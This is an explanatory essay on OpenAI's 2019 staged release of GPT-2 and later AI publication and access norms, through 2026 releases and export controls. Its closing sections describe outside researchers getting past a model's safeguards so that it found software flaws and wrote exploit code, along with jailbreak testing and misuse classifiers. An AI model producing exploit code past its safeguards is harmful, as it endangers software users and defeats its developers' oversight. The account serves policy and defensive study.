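# The Legacy of OpenAI's GPT-2 Staged Release for AI Publication Norms

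## What did OpenAI do with GPT-2 in 2019, and what did it find?

OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, announced its language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It published only a small version at first and withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. Over the next nine months, it released three larger versions, the last of which was the full model. OpenAI came to call this a staged release, in which a developer releases a model, or its more capable versions, in steps and uses the time between steps to study the risks.

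The decision set off a dispute about publication norms in AI, the shared expectations about what researchers disclose, when, to whom and after what review. The dispute concerns both whether GPT-2 was dangerous and whether OpenAI's way of releasing it set a good precedent. Answering the first question does not settle the second, because a cautious procedure can be worthwhile even if the first model to go through it turns out to be harmless.

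### The model and its weights

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word of a text from all the previous words. The training text was 40 gigabytes from 8 million web pages, which OpenAI collected by following links that Reddit users had posted and other users had voted up. Given an opening, the finished model continues it in a similar style. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), described samples that stayed coherent for a page or more, along with errors such as fires burning under water. About half of the attempts on familiar subjects like Brexit gave a reasonable sample, but the model could do badly on technical subjects.

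OpenAI chiefly withheld the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The full GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion of these numbers, also called parameters. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer and fine-tune it, which means training it further on texts they choose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a developer cannot take back a release of weights. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but this does not remove copies that people have already downloaded or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version. A decision to withhold weights can be reversed at any time, and this asymmetry is the basic argument for releasing a model in stages.

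### The announcement of February 2019

OpenAI described its decision as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It published a technical paper, the small model and the code for generating text from it, but withheld the weights of the larger models, the training data and the training code. The post named four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or faked posts for social media, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). Text of this sort already existed, and the common worry was that a model could make it cheaper to produce. OpenAI could demonstrate this on a small scale by fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and having it write new ones with a chosen star rating.

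OpenAI wrote in the post that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" to do this, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work and publish it themselves. It said that withholding the weights would only limit how many groups could do so at first and give the field time to talk. OpenAI had another reason, which held even if GPT-2 was not dangerous. Researchers in biotechnology and cybersecurity had long debated how to publish work with clear potential for misuse, and OpenAI wanted AI researchers to have a case of their own to debate.

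### When staged release became the plan

The term "staged release" first appears in a May 2019 update to OpenAI's original February post. In February, OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months. On an early version of its GPT-2 code page, it offered the small model "for now" and wrote, "We are still considering release of the larger models." In the May update, OpenAI introduced both staged release and partnership-based sharing, in which a developer gives an unreleased model to chosen outside researchers under a legal agreement.

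MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) also reports that OpenAI revised its stance in May. CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, a retrospective from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the same chronology.

Later accounts make the staged release sound more planned than it probably was. In November 2019 OpenAI wrote of "our original staged release plan". Miles Brundage, who took part in the release decisions, recalled years later that the model came out "incrementally, with lessons shared at each step", as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. His description is fair, but it does not show that the steps were planned from the start. OpenAI most likely left the larger releases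 undecided in February and settled on a series of steps about three months later, so the procedure was partly improvised.

| Date (2019) | Parameters | Share of the full model | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million (first reported as 117 million) | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million (first reported as 345 million) | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text, a simple detector |
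| August | 774 million | 50% | First version of a report on social impacts, a template sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A stronger detector, the updated report |

The two smallest models each have two published parameter counts because OpenAI miscounted at first and later corrected the numbers on its code page, *GPT-2*. Older articles often give the original counts.

OpenAI gave reasons at each step. In May it judged that the 355-million-parameter model carried more risk of misuse than the small model but substantially less than the full one, and that many others could already train something similar. In August it expected to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model changed its mind, but it set no threshold for either.

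### The partners and their terms

Four institutions signed up to study GPT-2. Cornell University studied how readers respond to machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods can still detect the model's text after the model is fine-tuned.

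*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's full account of the episode, contains the partnership terms. A partner could use the model only for approved research, could not pass it on or earn money from it, and had to report progress every four weeks. Thirty days before submitting any paper, the partner had to send OpenAI the manuscript, and OpenAI could refuse permission to publish on safety grounds alone. The terms limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's. Because of these terms, and because the Cornell and Middlebury researchers also co-authored OpenAI's report, the studies were collaborations with the developer rather than outside audits.

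### How convincing the text was

By August, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, who ran the Cornell study, had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. For that survey, a person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a disinformation team might. OpenAI wrote that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models.

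For a second survey, Kreps and McCain removed the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of one newspaper report about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed unwanted text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was on scales of 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

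The 355-million model averaged 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The first increase was 0.65 points. The second was 0.19 points and was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. One reason OpenAI gave for releasing the full model in November was that it seemed to add little to the 774-million model, which anyone could already download. Later writers use the term "marginal risk" for the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

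The inference is reasonable, but the survey supports it only loosely. Kreps and McCain expected the gap to become significant with more respondents. The full model's best stories also did better, with 19 of its 200 readers giving top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model. This matters because a propagandist who selects samples cares about the best ones. All the stories were generated from a single news item. Timing is also a problem, because the larger jump in credibility came with the 774-million-parameter model, which OpenAI had released two months before the survey was written up in October. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns more generally that small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up over successive releases.

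In their comments, many readers noted errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible overall. Some suspected "fake news", but none mentioned that a machine might have written it.

### Signs of misuse

The Middlebury researchers tested whether someone could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. They fine-tuned separate copies on writings from four extremist ideologies, then used word frequencies and topic analysis to check whether the output matched the ideology of its source. It mostly did, but it was sometimes muddled where a source text had presented an opponent's argument in order to attack it. The study showed that the model could imitate extremist writing, but the researchers did not test whether the imitations would persuade or recruit anyone, and a survey of readers was still to come. OpenAI had said in August that a partner's findings might change its plan, but it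 still published the full model.

Whether anybody was in fact misusing GPT-2 was a separate inquiry. OpenAI's staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements, and consulted security experts and officials. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible misusers into three tiers by skill and resources:

- People with little skill, who might act from ideology or plain curiosity.
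- People with moderate programming ability, who could build a tool for spam or fake news.
- Highly skilled and well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those working for states. Security specialists call them advanced persistent threats.

OpenAI found discussion of misuse in public forums and a few explicit plans, but no clear sharing of malicious code. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little understanding of machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues attributed their interest to press coverage of the February announcement, which suggests that publicizing the risks had itself drawn attention to misuse. By November, staff had seen some discussion of spam and phishing but no sign that anyone was building tools for either.

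This is decent evidence about amateurs but very little evidence about the top tier, which Solaiman and colleagues considered the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2. Such groups do not plan on open forums, and OpenAI wrote that it could not devote significant resources to tracking them. OpenAI also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, but it did not say what they had done. Its November finding of "no strong evidence of misuse so far" was therefore limited by where it could look. The same limit weakens the August plan to pause the release at signs of misuse, because undetected misuse would not trigger a pause.

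### Detecting machine-written text

Releasing GPT-2 would matter less if platforms could reliably recognise its output. OpenAI's first detector was a simple program that looked at single words and pairs of words. On an even mix of human and machine texts, it classified 88% correctly when the small model wrote the machine texts and 74% when the full model did. Detection was easier when the generator chose each word from only the 40 most likely candidates than when it chose less predictably. When OpenAI fine-tuned the generator on Amazon reviews without changing the detector, accuracy fell to 76%. The detector OpenAI built for the November release, based on another language model called RoBERTa, was about 95% accurate on text from the full GPT-2.

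The tests used an even mix of human and machine text, unlike the internet in 2019. If 1% of 10,000 articles are synthetic and a detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds, it flags 95 of the 100 synthetic articles and 495 of the 9,900 human ones. Only 95 of those 590 flags, or 16%, are correct, and the rest fall on human writers. With 99.9% accuracy, the detector flags about 100 synthetic articles and 10 human ones, so about 91% of its flags are correct.

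In August, OpenAI estimated that a working system would need to be between 99.9% and 99.99% accurate. In November, it judged 95% accuracy too low for a detector to work alone. It recommended adding human judgment, public education and metadata, meaning information about a text other than its content, such as how fast an account posts or how many accounts share one internet address.

By the same arithmetic, a detector that misses most machine text can still be useful. The Middlebury team tested text from its own fine-tuned models with Grover, a system for writing and detecting fake news from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Grover caught only a small share of this text, but it almost never mislabelled human writing. The team argued that if such a detector flags even one or two per cent of the posts from a network of accounts, investigators have grounds to suspect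 a language model. The sample was small, and the method needs a large volume of text from one source, so it would not help a reader with a single article.

### The final release and three recommendations

OpenAI released the full model in November 2019. Besides the Cornell scores and the quiet forums, it cited useful applications of the smaller versions, including code completion and grammar correction. By then, other groups had reproduced GPT-2 or published larger models, so withholding it offered less protection than before. OpenAI acknowledged the larger models but wrote that it had kept to its release plan to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

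Solaiman and colleagues closed their report with three recommendations for AI researchers. The first was to build frameworks for weighing a publication's benefits against its harms, and to involve people outside AI when the work affects them. OpenAI had found it difficult to weigh benefits and harms before publication, and had begun work on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and research groups.

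Solaiman and colleagues also wanted shared arrangements for risk analysis, so that outsiders could study a model before its release. Each GPT-2 agreement had taken a long time to negotiate. They suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms, as holders of genetic data already do. They cautioned that every added partner makes a leak or a hack more likely, and that private sharing can leave researchers without large computing budgets further behind.

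The last recommendation was for laboratories to talk to one another before they publish, because how much one laboratory achieves by withholding a model depends on what the others are about to do. In February 2019 OpenAI did not know whether or when others would release a comparable model, and afterwards it was largely unable to learn how far attempts to reproduce GPT-2 had progressed.

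## What publication rules did researchers propose afterwards, and were they adopted?

The debate that OpenAI had asked for began within weeks. In early March 2019, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI hosted a dinner where guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company. They had to decide whether to publish a breakthrough with possible malicious uses, such as a system that generates realistic video or finds flaws in software automatically. GPT-2 had inspired the event, according to Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley (2019), in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*

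Afterwards, 20 AI researchers answered a short survey. Some thought openness was still the best norm in almost all cases, some thought review before publication could be useful, and others favoured sharing within trusted circles. They agreed that if the field restricted publication, every organisation should follow the same rules. Leibowicz and colleagues called the survey unscientific. They also doubted that one company's review could keep a result secret for good, because other laboratories might be close to finding it too. A review could more realistically delay publication by months or years, which helps only if someone uses the time to prepare defences.

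The Partnership on AI was an obvious place to look for common rules. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched it in 2016, as Parloff reported in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* (2016). By the end of 2019 it had more than 100 member organisations, including universities and civil liberties groups. Its *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020) lists OpenAI among them. The Partnership develops and promotes good practice but does not regulate its members. Its publication norms project with OpenAI began in June 2019 and led to a white paper almost two years later.

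### Early proposals

In October 2019, shortly before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof called for shared norms in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*. Crootof argued that OpenAI had started a necessary conversation whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous enough to withhold. OpenAI had concentrated on deliberate misuse and bias, but Crootof wanted researchers to consider accidents and slow changes to society as well. Under this proposal, researchers would ask how likely, large and lasting each harm would be, whether victims could trace it to its source, and what benefits the world would lose if the work stayed private.

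Crootof left open whether researchers, their institution, an independent board or a government should do the weighing, and different harms might need different bodies. Crootof also described a "pretext problem", in which a company may exaggerate a danger to justify secrecy that serves its own interests. To address this, Crootof proposed that researchers explain what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can criticise weak reasons. This helps, but outsiders struggle to judge the reasons for withholding a model they cannot test.

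Meanwhile, the Partnership was collecting alternatives to the choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Its contributors included Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone, who had written a paper in 2019 on release practices for research on synthetic media. The Partnership on AI grouped the options on its project page by four questions:

- **When to release.** Researchers can wait until defences are ready, release in stages, announce a fixed date, or hold back until an outside event, such as a rival being about to publish. They can also set a date for reconsidering.
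- **Who gets access.** They can share the work with chosen experts or ask people to apply.
- **Which parts to release.** A project consists of findings, data, code and a trained model, and researchers can treat each differently. Code that trains a model on one chip, for example, is less open to misuse than code that runs easily on hundreds.
- **On what terms.** A licence or contract can limit what recipients do, although it will not stop someone who is willing to break it.

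Staged release is one entry on this list, and researchers can combine it with others, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2.

### Comparisons with software security and biology

Much of the argument over GPT-2 drew on computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker first and the public only after the maker has had time to fix it. OpenAI called its decision "responsible disclosure," a term from this practice. Critics used the same comparison to argue for openness. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two Brown University students who had published a replica of GPT-2, pointed out that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month.

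In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that both sides relied on a poor comparison. They proposed weighing how much a publication helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain only if they can use the knowledge and could not have obtained it otherwise. Defenders gain if the publication tells them something new, an effective defence exists, and they can put it into use without too much expense or effort.

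Software flaws do well on this test. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. AI misuse more often exploits social habits. In Shevlane and Dafoe's example, criminals committed fraud by imitating a chief executive's voice over the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no update can remove. The Partnership on AI noticed a related difficulty with realistic fake video, which exploits human eyesight and so leaves no manufacturer to warn in advance.

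Detection does not fully solve the problem. A person producing fake text can discard whatever a detector catches. When Grover's developers filtered the output of their fake-news system, mentioned earlier, in this way, the remaining text was harder to detect. Detecting faked voices might require monitoring private calls.

Biology is a closer comparison in some respects. Some viruses have no vaccine, so instructions for making those viruses may help an attacker more than a defender. But biologists have not settled their own publication rules. In 2018, a journal published a method for synthesising horsepox despite warnings that it could help someone recreate smallpox.

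Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They considered only deliberate misuse, left out the other benefits of openness, and did not measure how much publication helps attackers or defenders. Their argument therefore weakens the claim that openness always improves security, but it doesn't show that any particular model should stay private.

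Their framework also says that a release most helps people who have the skill to use a model but not to create one. Trained weights are especially useful to those who cannot pay for the training. This description fits the middle tier in OpenAI's analysis of misusers better than the state-backed groups at the top, some of which may be able to build their own models.

Shevlane and Dafoe disagreed with part of the reasoning behind OpenAI's final release. They thought researchers should disregard the argument that a publication adds little to existing work or that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If every laboratory reasons this way, none will show restraint, so researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good reason for common rules, but a weaker guide for a laboratory whose rivals have already published.

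### The white paper of May 2021

The Partnership on AI published *Managing the Risks of AI Research* on 6 May 2021. The report has six recommendations, two for each of three audiences. They concern "downstream consequences", the Partnership's term for the effects of research after publication, including misuse and accidents.

| Audience | Recommendation | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Individual researchers | Disclose more in papers | Reporting the contribution and its purpose, possible consequences, and computing power used |
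| Individual researchers | Make discussion of consequences normal | Holding seminars and asking colleagues, including those in other disciplines, what they foresee |
| Research leaders | Review consequences early | Raising the subject when a project is still an idea and can easily change |
| Research leaders | Commend people who identify harms | Supporting researchers who might otherwise fear for their funding or reputation |
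| Conferences and journals | Judge how well authors engage with consequences | Treating this as part of peer review, like engagement with earlier literature |
| Conferences and journals | Review risk separately | Having experts from several disciplines assess papers that may cause serious harm |

The Partnership wanted the amount of reflection to match the size of a paper's contribution. Otherwise, every paper on face recognition might repeat the same warning about surveillance. An author making a small improvement could cite an existing discussion in a sentence or two, while an author presenting a breakthrough would discuss more fully what the new work makes possible. The Partnership acknowledged that authors might understate their contributions to avoid writing the longer discussion.

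Reporting how much computing power an experiment used helps other scientists repeat it and estimate its environmental cost. It also indicates what a malicious group would need to train a similar model, which affects how much protection withholding the weights provides.

Under the last two recommendations, peer reviewers would judge whether an author had thought carefully about risks, and a separate panel would decide whether those risks were serious enough to limit publication. The panel was not to rely only on the author's account of the risks. Otherwise, authors who disclosed risks would be more likely to face rejection than those who didn't, and authors would soon learn to leave out the worst ones.

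Staged release has only a small place in this scheme. It is an option when a paper is good enough to publish but a panel considers it a significant risk. Other options are to remove sensitive details or give the code only to vetted people. OpenAI had tried staged release as a possible model for the field, but the Partnership on AI wanted to keep such measures for "rare cases" and considered the widest possible publication the responsible choice for most research.

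### Doubts and unfinished business

The Partnership devoted a section of the white paper to how its proposals could go wrong. They would add work for researchers with deadlines and for reviewers who were already overstretched. Badly designed rules could become a formality and turn researchers against the whole idea. A completed review might also create a false sense of security, since even careful people will miss some consequences. A published list of possible misuses could give malicious readers ideas, and researchers might avoid basic science that has no obvious social benefit.

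It also left three large questions open. One was whether AI needs an advisory body like the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises on biological research that others could misuse. The board's record is mixed. It once recommended removing parts of some bird flu research, then reversed its position after seeing a revised manuscript, so it never became clear whether the researchers would have followed the advice. It is also a national body, while AI research is international.

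Another question was whether to sort AI research into risk levels, as laboratories do with dangerous microbes. The Partnership suggested some signs of higher risk, including techniques that let people do something on a vastly larger scale and systems that impersonate humans. GPT-2 arguably showed both signs. The Partnership did not propose the levels themselves, so conferences had no shared standard for deciding which papers needed a second review.

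The remaining gap concerned products. AI companies often turn research into products without a clear boundary between the two, and the Partnership found no established safety rules like those in aviation.

### What happened at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, provides the best evidence of how such rules work in practice. In 2020, it required every paper to include a broader impact statement describing the work's possible good and bad effects on society. Peer reviewers could also refer papers to a team of ethics experts. NeurIPS had therefore tried versions of the Partnership's last two recommendations before the white paper appeared.

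*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10% effectively opted out, for instance by writing "Not applicable", which NeurIPS allowed for work with no foreseeable application. The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for papers on applications. Statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, and covered misuse, fairness and energy use.

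Authors tended to emphasise positive consequences. Words related to "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, compared with 3.6 for words related to "negative". Ashurst and colleagues called this a crude measure, because a sentence about curing disease can be positive without using any such word. However, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 statements closely for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* and also found some that left out negative consequences.

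The requirement also seems to have produced more discussion of familiar topics than of deliberate misuse, the kind of harm that had worried OpenAI. "Privacy" appeared 403 times across all the statements and "malicious" 113 times. This does not prove that authors neglected misuse, because many papers had no obvious malicious use.

NeurIPS gave authors little reason to do more, since its guidance was brief and its rules were hard to reconcile. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that the conference's advice page ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its impact statement, while the call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds. A cautious author could conclude that admitting a risk might get the paper rejected, which is the incentive the Partnership later warned against. In a small survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, most authors had spent less than two hours on their statement.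 However, 16% of respondents had sought outside help, and three quarters of theory papers included a statement although their authors could have declined.

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist. The organisers explained that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom in how they discussed their work's effects on society. One item on the checklist was whether authors had discussed potential negative effects. The change removed the invitation to describe only benefits, but made the discussions harder to find and compare. The discussions now counted towards the page limit, although authors received one extra page for this and other new requirements. Neither the statement nor the checklist required staged release.

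### Tracing the influence

The dates do not support a chain of influence from GPT-2 to the white paper to the conference rules. NeurIPS announced its checklist in March 2021, about six weeks before the white paper, and the Partnership cited it as an encouraging example. In March 2018, eleven months before OpenAI announced GPT-2, the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues had already proposed using peer review to make authors discuss the negative effects of their work. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that the NeurIPS requirement mirrored this proposal, and the conference website linked to it.

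The Partnership did have some influence on the checklist, through a workshop on broader impacts that it helped run at the 2020 conference. Ashurst and colleagues report that the organisers considered views from that workshop when they revised the rules. The organisers also drew on a survey of authors and on practice in other fields.

The evidence that GPT-2 influenced other developers is more direct. According to Crootof, Grover's developers at first withheld their largest model partly because of OpenAI's argument. Connor Leahy, an independent programmer who had replicated GPT-2, decided against publishing his copy because he wanted to support norms of responsible release.

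Salesforce, a software company and Partnership member, took part in the effort to develop publication norms but rejected OpenAI's caution. In September 2019 it published CTRL, a large language model, in full. Solaiman and colleagues list that decision among early trials of processes based on the Partnership's project. Richard Socher, the company's chief scientist, argued that such models posed dangers and that researchers needed access to them to build defences.

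Conference rules cover only work submitted to a conference, so a NeurIPS review would not have controlled OpenAI's release of GPT-2. To address this gap, the Partnership published guidance in 2023 for companies that deploy foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers use to build products.

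## How have AI companies limited access to models since GPT-2?

Companies have many options between publishing a model's weights and keeping the model to themselves. Irene Solaiman, lead author on OpenAI's GPT-2 report, later moved to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Her paper *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options on a scale of six levels.

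| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Gopher, a DeepMind language model |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or app for using the model | Midjourney, an image generator |
| API | A connection through which their own software can use the model | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | OPT-175B, a Meta language model |
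| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, a language model by volunteer researchers |

A developer can offer a model to everyone or only to approved users at the hosted, API and downloadable levels. Approval works better when the model stays on computers the developer controls, because the developer can monitor its use and withdraw access. The term "structured access" covers the hosted and API levels, where people use a model without receiving its weights.

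The staged level fits awkwardly on this scale, because it describes a change over time and the other five describe what outsiders have at one moment. GPT-2 itself ended up downloadable. To compare staged releases, it helps to ask what the developer changes from one step to the next:

- **Model size.** OpenAI released larger and larger versions of GPT-2. Each step was permanent.
- **Users.** The developer gives a model to a small group first and admits more people later.
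- **Abilities.** Many people can use the model, but the developer blocks certain tasks and lifts the block only for vetted users, or for everyone once safeguards improve.

Companies cannot easily block a downloaded model's abilities, because users can remove the safeguards. Companies that stage a release by gradually adding users or abilities therefore usually keep the weights private.

Solaiman found that limiting access became more common after GPT-2. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open, while large companies usually kept their more powerful ones closed. The timing does not show that GPT-2 caused the change, because models were also becoming more expensive to train and more valuable to sell.

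### Private services and leaked weights, 2020 to 2025

In June 2020, OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an API, at first to a limited group, instead of releasing the weights in stages as it had with GPT-2. It never published GPT-3's weights, and the restrictions had no planned end, whereas GPT-2's had been temporary. OpenAI said that income from the API would help pay for research and that it could cut off anyone who misused the model. Because these commercial and safety reasons favoured the same decision, outsiders could not tell how much each one influenced it, which is the pretext problem that Crootof had described the year before.

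Other developers tried to share weights gradually and lost control of them. In August 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Stability AI intended to publish them anyway, so the leak mainly reduced its time to prepare.

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download. OpenAI's GPT-2 report had warned that sharing a model with partners carried this risk.

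In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had postponed the launch that summer for more safety tests. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes the chief executive's explanation that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back."

OpenAI then fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a capable attacker with the weights might. The altered model stayed below the "High" risk level in the company's safety rules and added little to what existing open-weight models could do. OpenAI had made the same marginal-risk argument for the full GPT-2, but its 2019 plan had no such threshold to compare results with.

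### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4-Cyber

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made the most cautious release since GPT-2. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the company's stated reason was that AI models had become better than "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. This skill helps both attackers and defenders, since both begin by finding a flaw.

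Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers could use a comparable model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. It also reported that the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws.

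This delay had a clearer purpose than the one in 2019. As Shevlane and Dafoe had noted, software flaws can be patched permanently, so defenders can use a head start to make lasting repairs. The GPT-2 partners could study synthetic text, but nobody could give readers similarly lasting protection against it.

The restriction also created a fairness problem. Anthropic alone chose which companies could protect themselves first, and many of the named partners were among the richest in the world. Smaller organisations had to wait if no Glasswing partner maintained their software. Anthropic later reduced this problem by inviting about 150 more organisations, as Engadget reported.

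OpenAI took a different approach a week later, on 14 April, when it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its public model GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. OpenAI offered access through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it had started in February that gives people more capable tools as they verify more about who they are. The programme is also an example of trusted access in the general sense, in which vetted users get a model, or abilities of a model, that the public does not.

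OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) set out plans to admit thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. OpenAI objected to choosing them by hand, writing that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to rely on identity checks and objective criteria, and to automate the process over time.

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's release of GPT-5.4-Cyber with Anthropic's narrower rollout. The contrast is smaller than OpenAI's language suggests. Only customers in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, and OpenAI began with a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. Everyone could already use the ordinary GPT-5.4, so OpenAI was restricting some abilities of a public model, whereas Anthropic was withholding a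 more capable model altogether. Differences between the models may therefore explain part of the difference in caution.

### One model for the public and for vetted users

In April, Anthropic said it hoped to release similar capabilities widely once it had strong enough safeguards. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it released the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and to the Glasswing partners as Claude Mythos 5.

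Fable 5 works with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user receives a notice. The classifiers also look for distillation attempts, in which someone collects a model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic staged access by both user and ability. It lifted the cybersecurity restrictions for the Glasswing partners and planned a separate programme to give selected biologists the model with the biology and chemistry restrictions lifted but the cybersecurity ones in place.

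Anthropic set the classifiers to be overcautious and expected them to stop some harmless requests. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate would be much higher for a biologist, because most biology and chemistry requests went to the weaker model.

The arrangement depends on classifiers that are hard to trick. A jailbreak is a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak unlocks many kinds of forbidden task. Participants in an outside contest spent more than 1,000 hours testing Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic wrote that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and expensive to find, and began keeping records of all use for 30 days to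 detect attacks.

### The export controls of June 2026

Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. It used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

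The government's letter cited national security but did not explain the concern in detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic argued that the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration. If this is right, foreigners barred from Fable 5 could still get the same result with other models. But Anthropic is the main public source for these details, and it had an interest in showing that the problem was minor.

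Anthropic also objected to the procedure. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process based on technical facts. It warned that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, companies could hardly release any new models.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's involvement. Anthropic said the classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. On 26 June, the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

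Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision and wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). He told the company in a letter that exporting the models no longer required a licence (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

At the same time, Anthropic committed to giving government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to reporting serious jailbreaks to them. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four proposed criteria: how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools (its marginal risk), how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily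 someone could discover it.

Structured access let Anthropic withdraw a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people and later restore it with stronger safeguards. OpenAI could not have done this with GPT-2 after releasing the full model in November 2019. But the same control meant that one government order could interrupt everyone's access, including that of the defenders who had just received Mythos 5.

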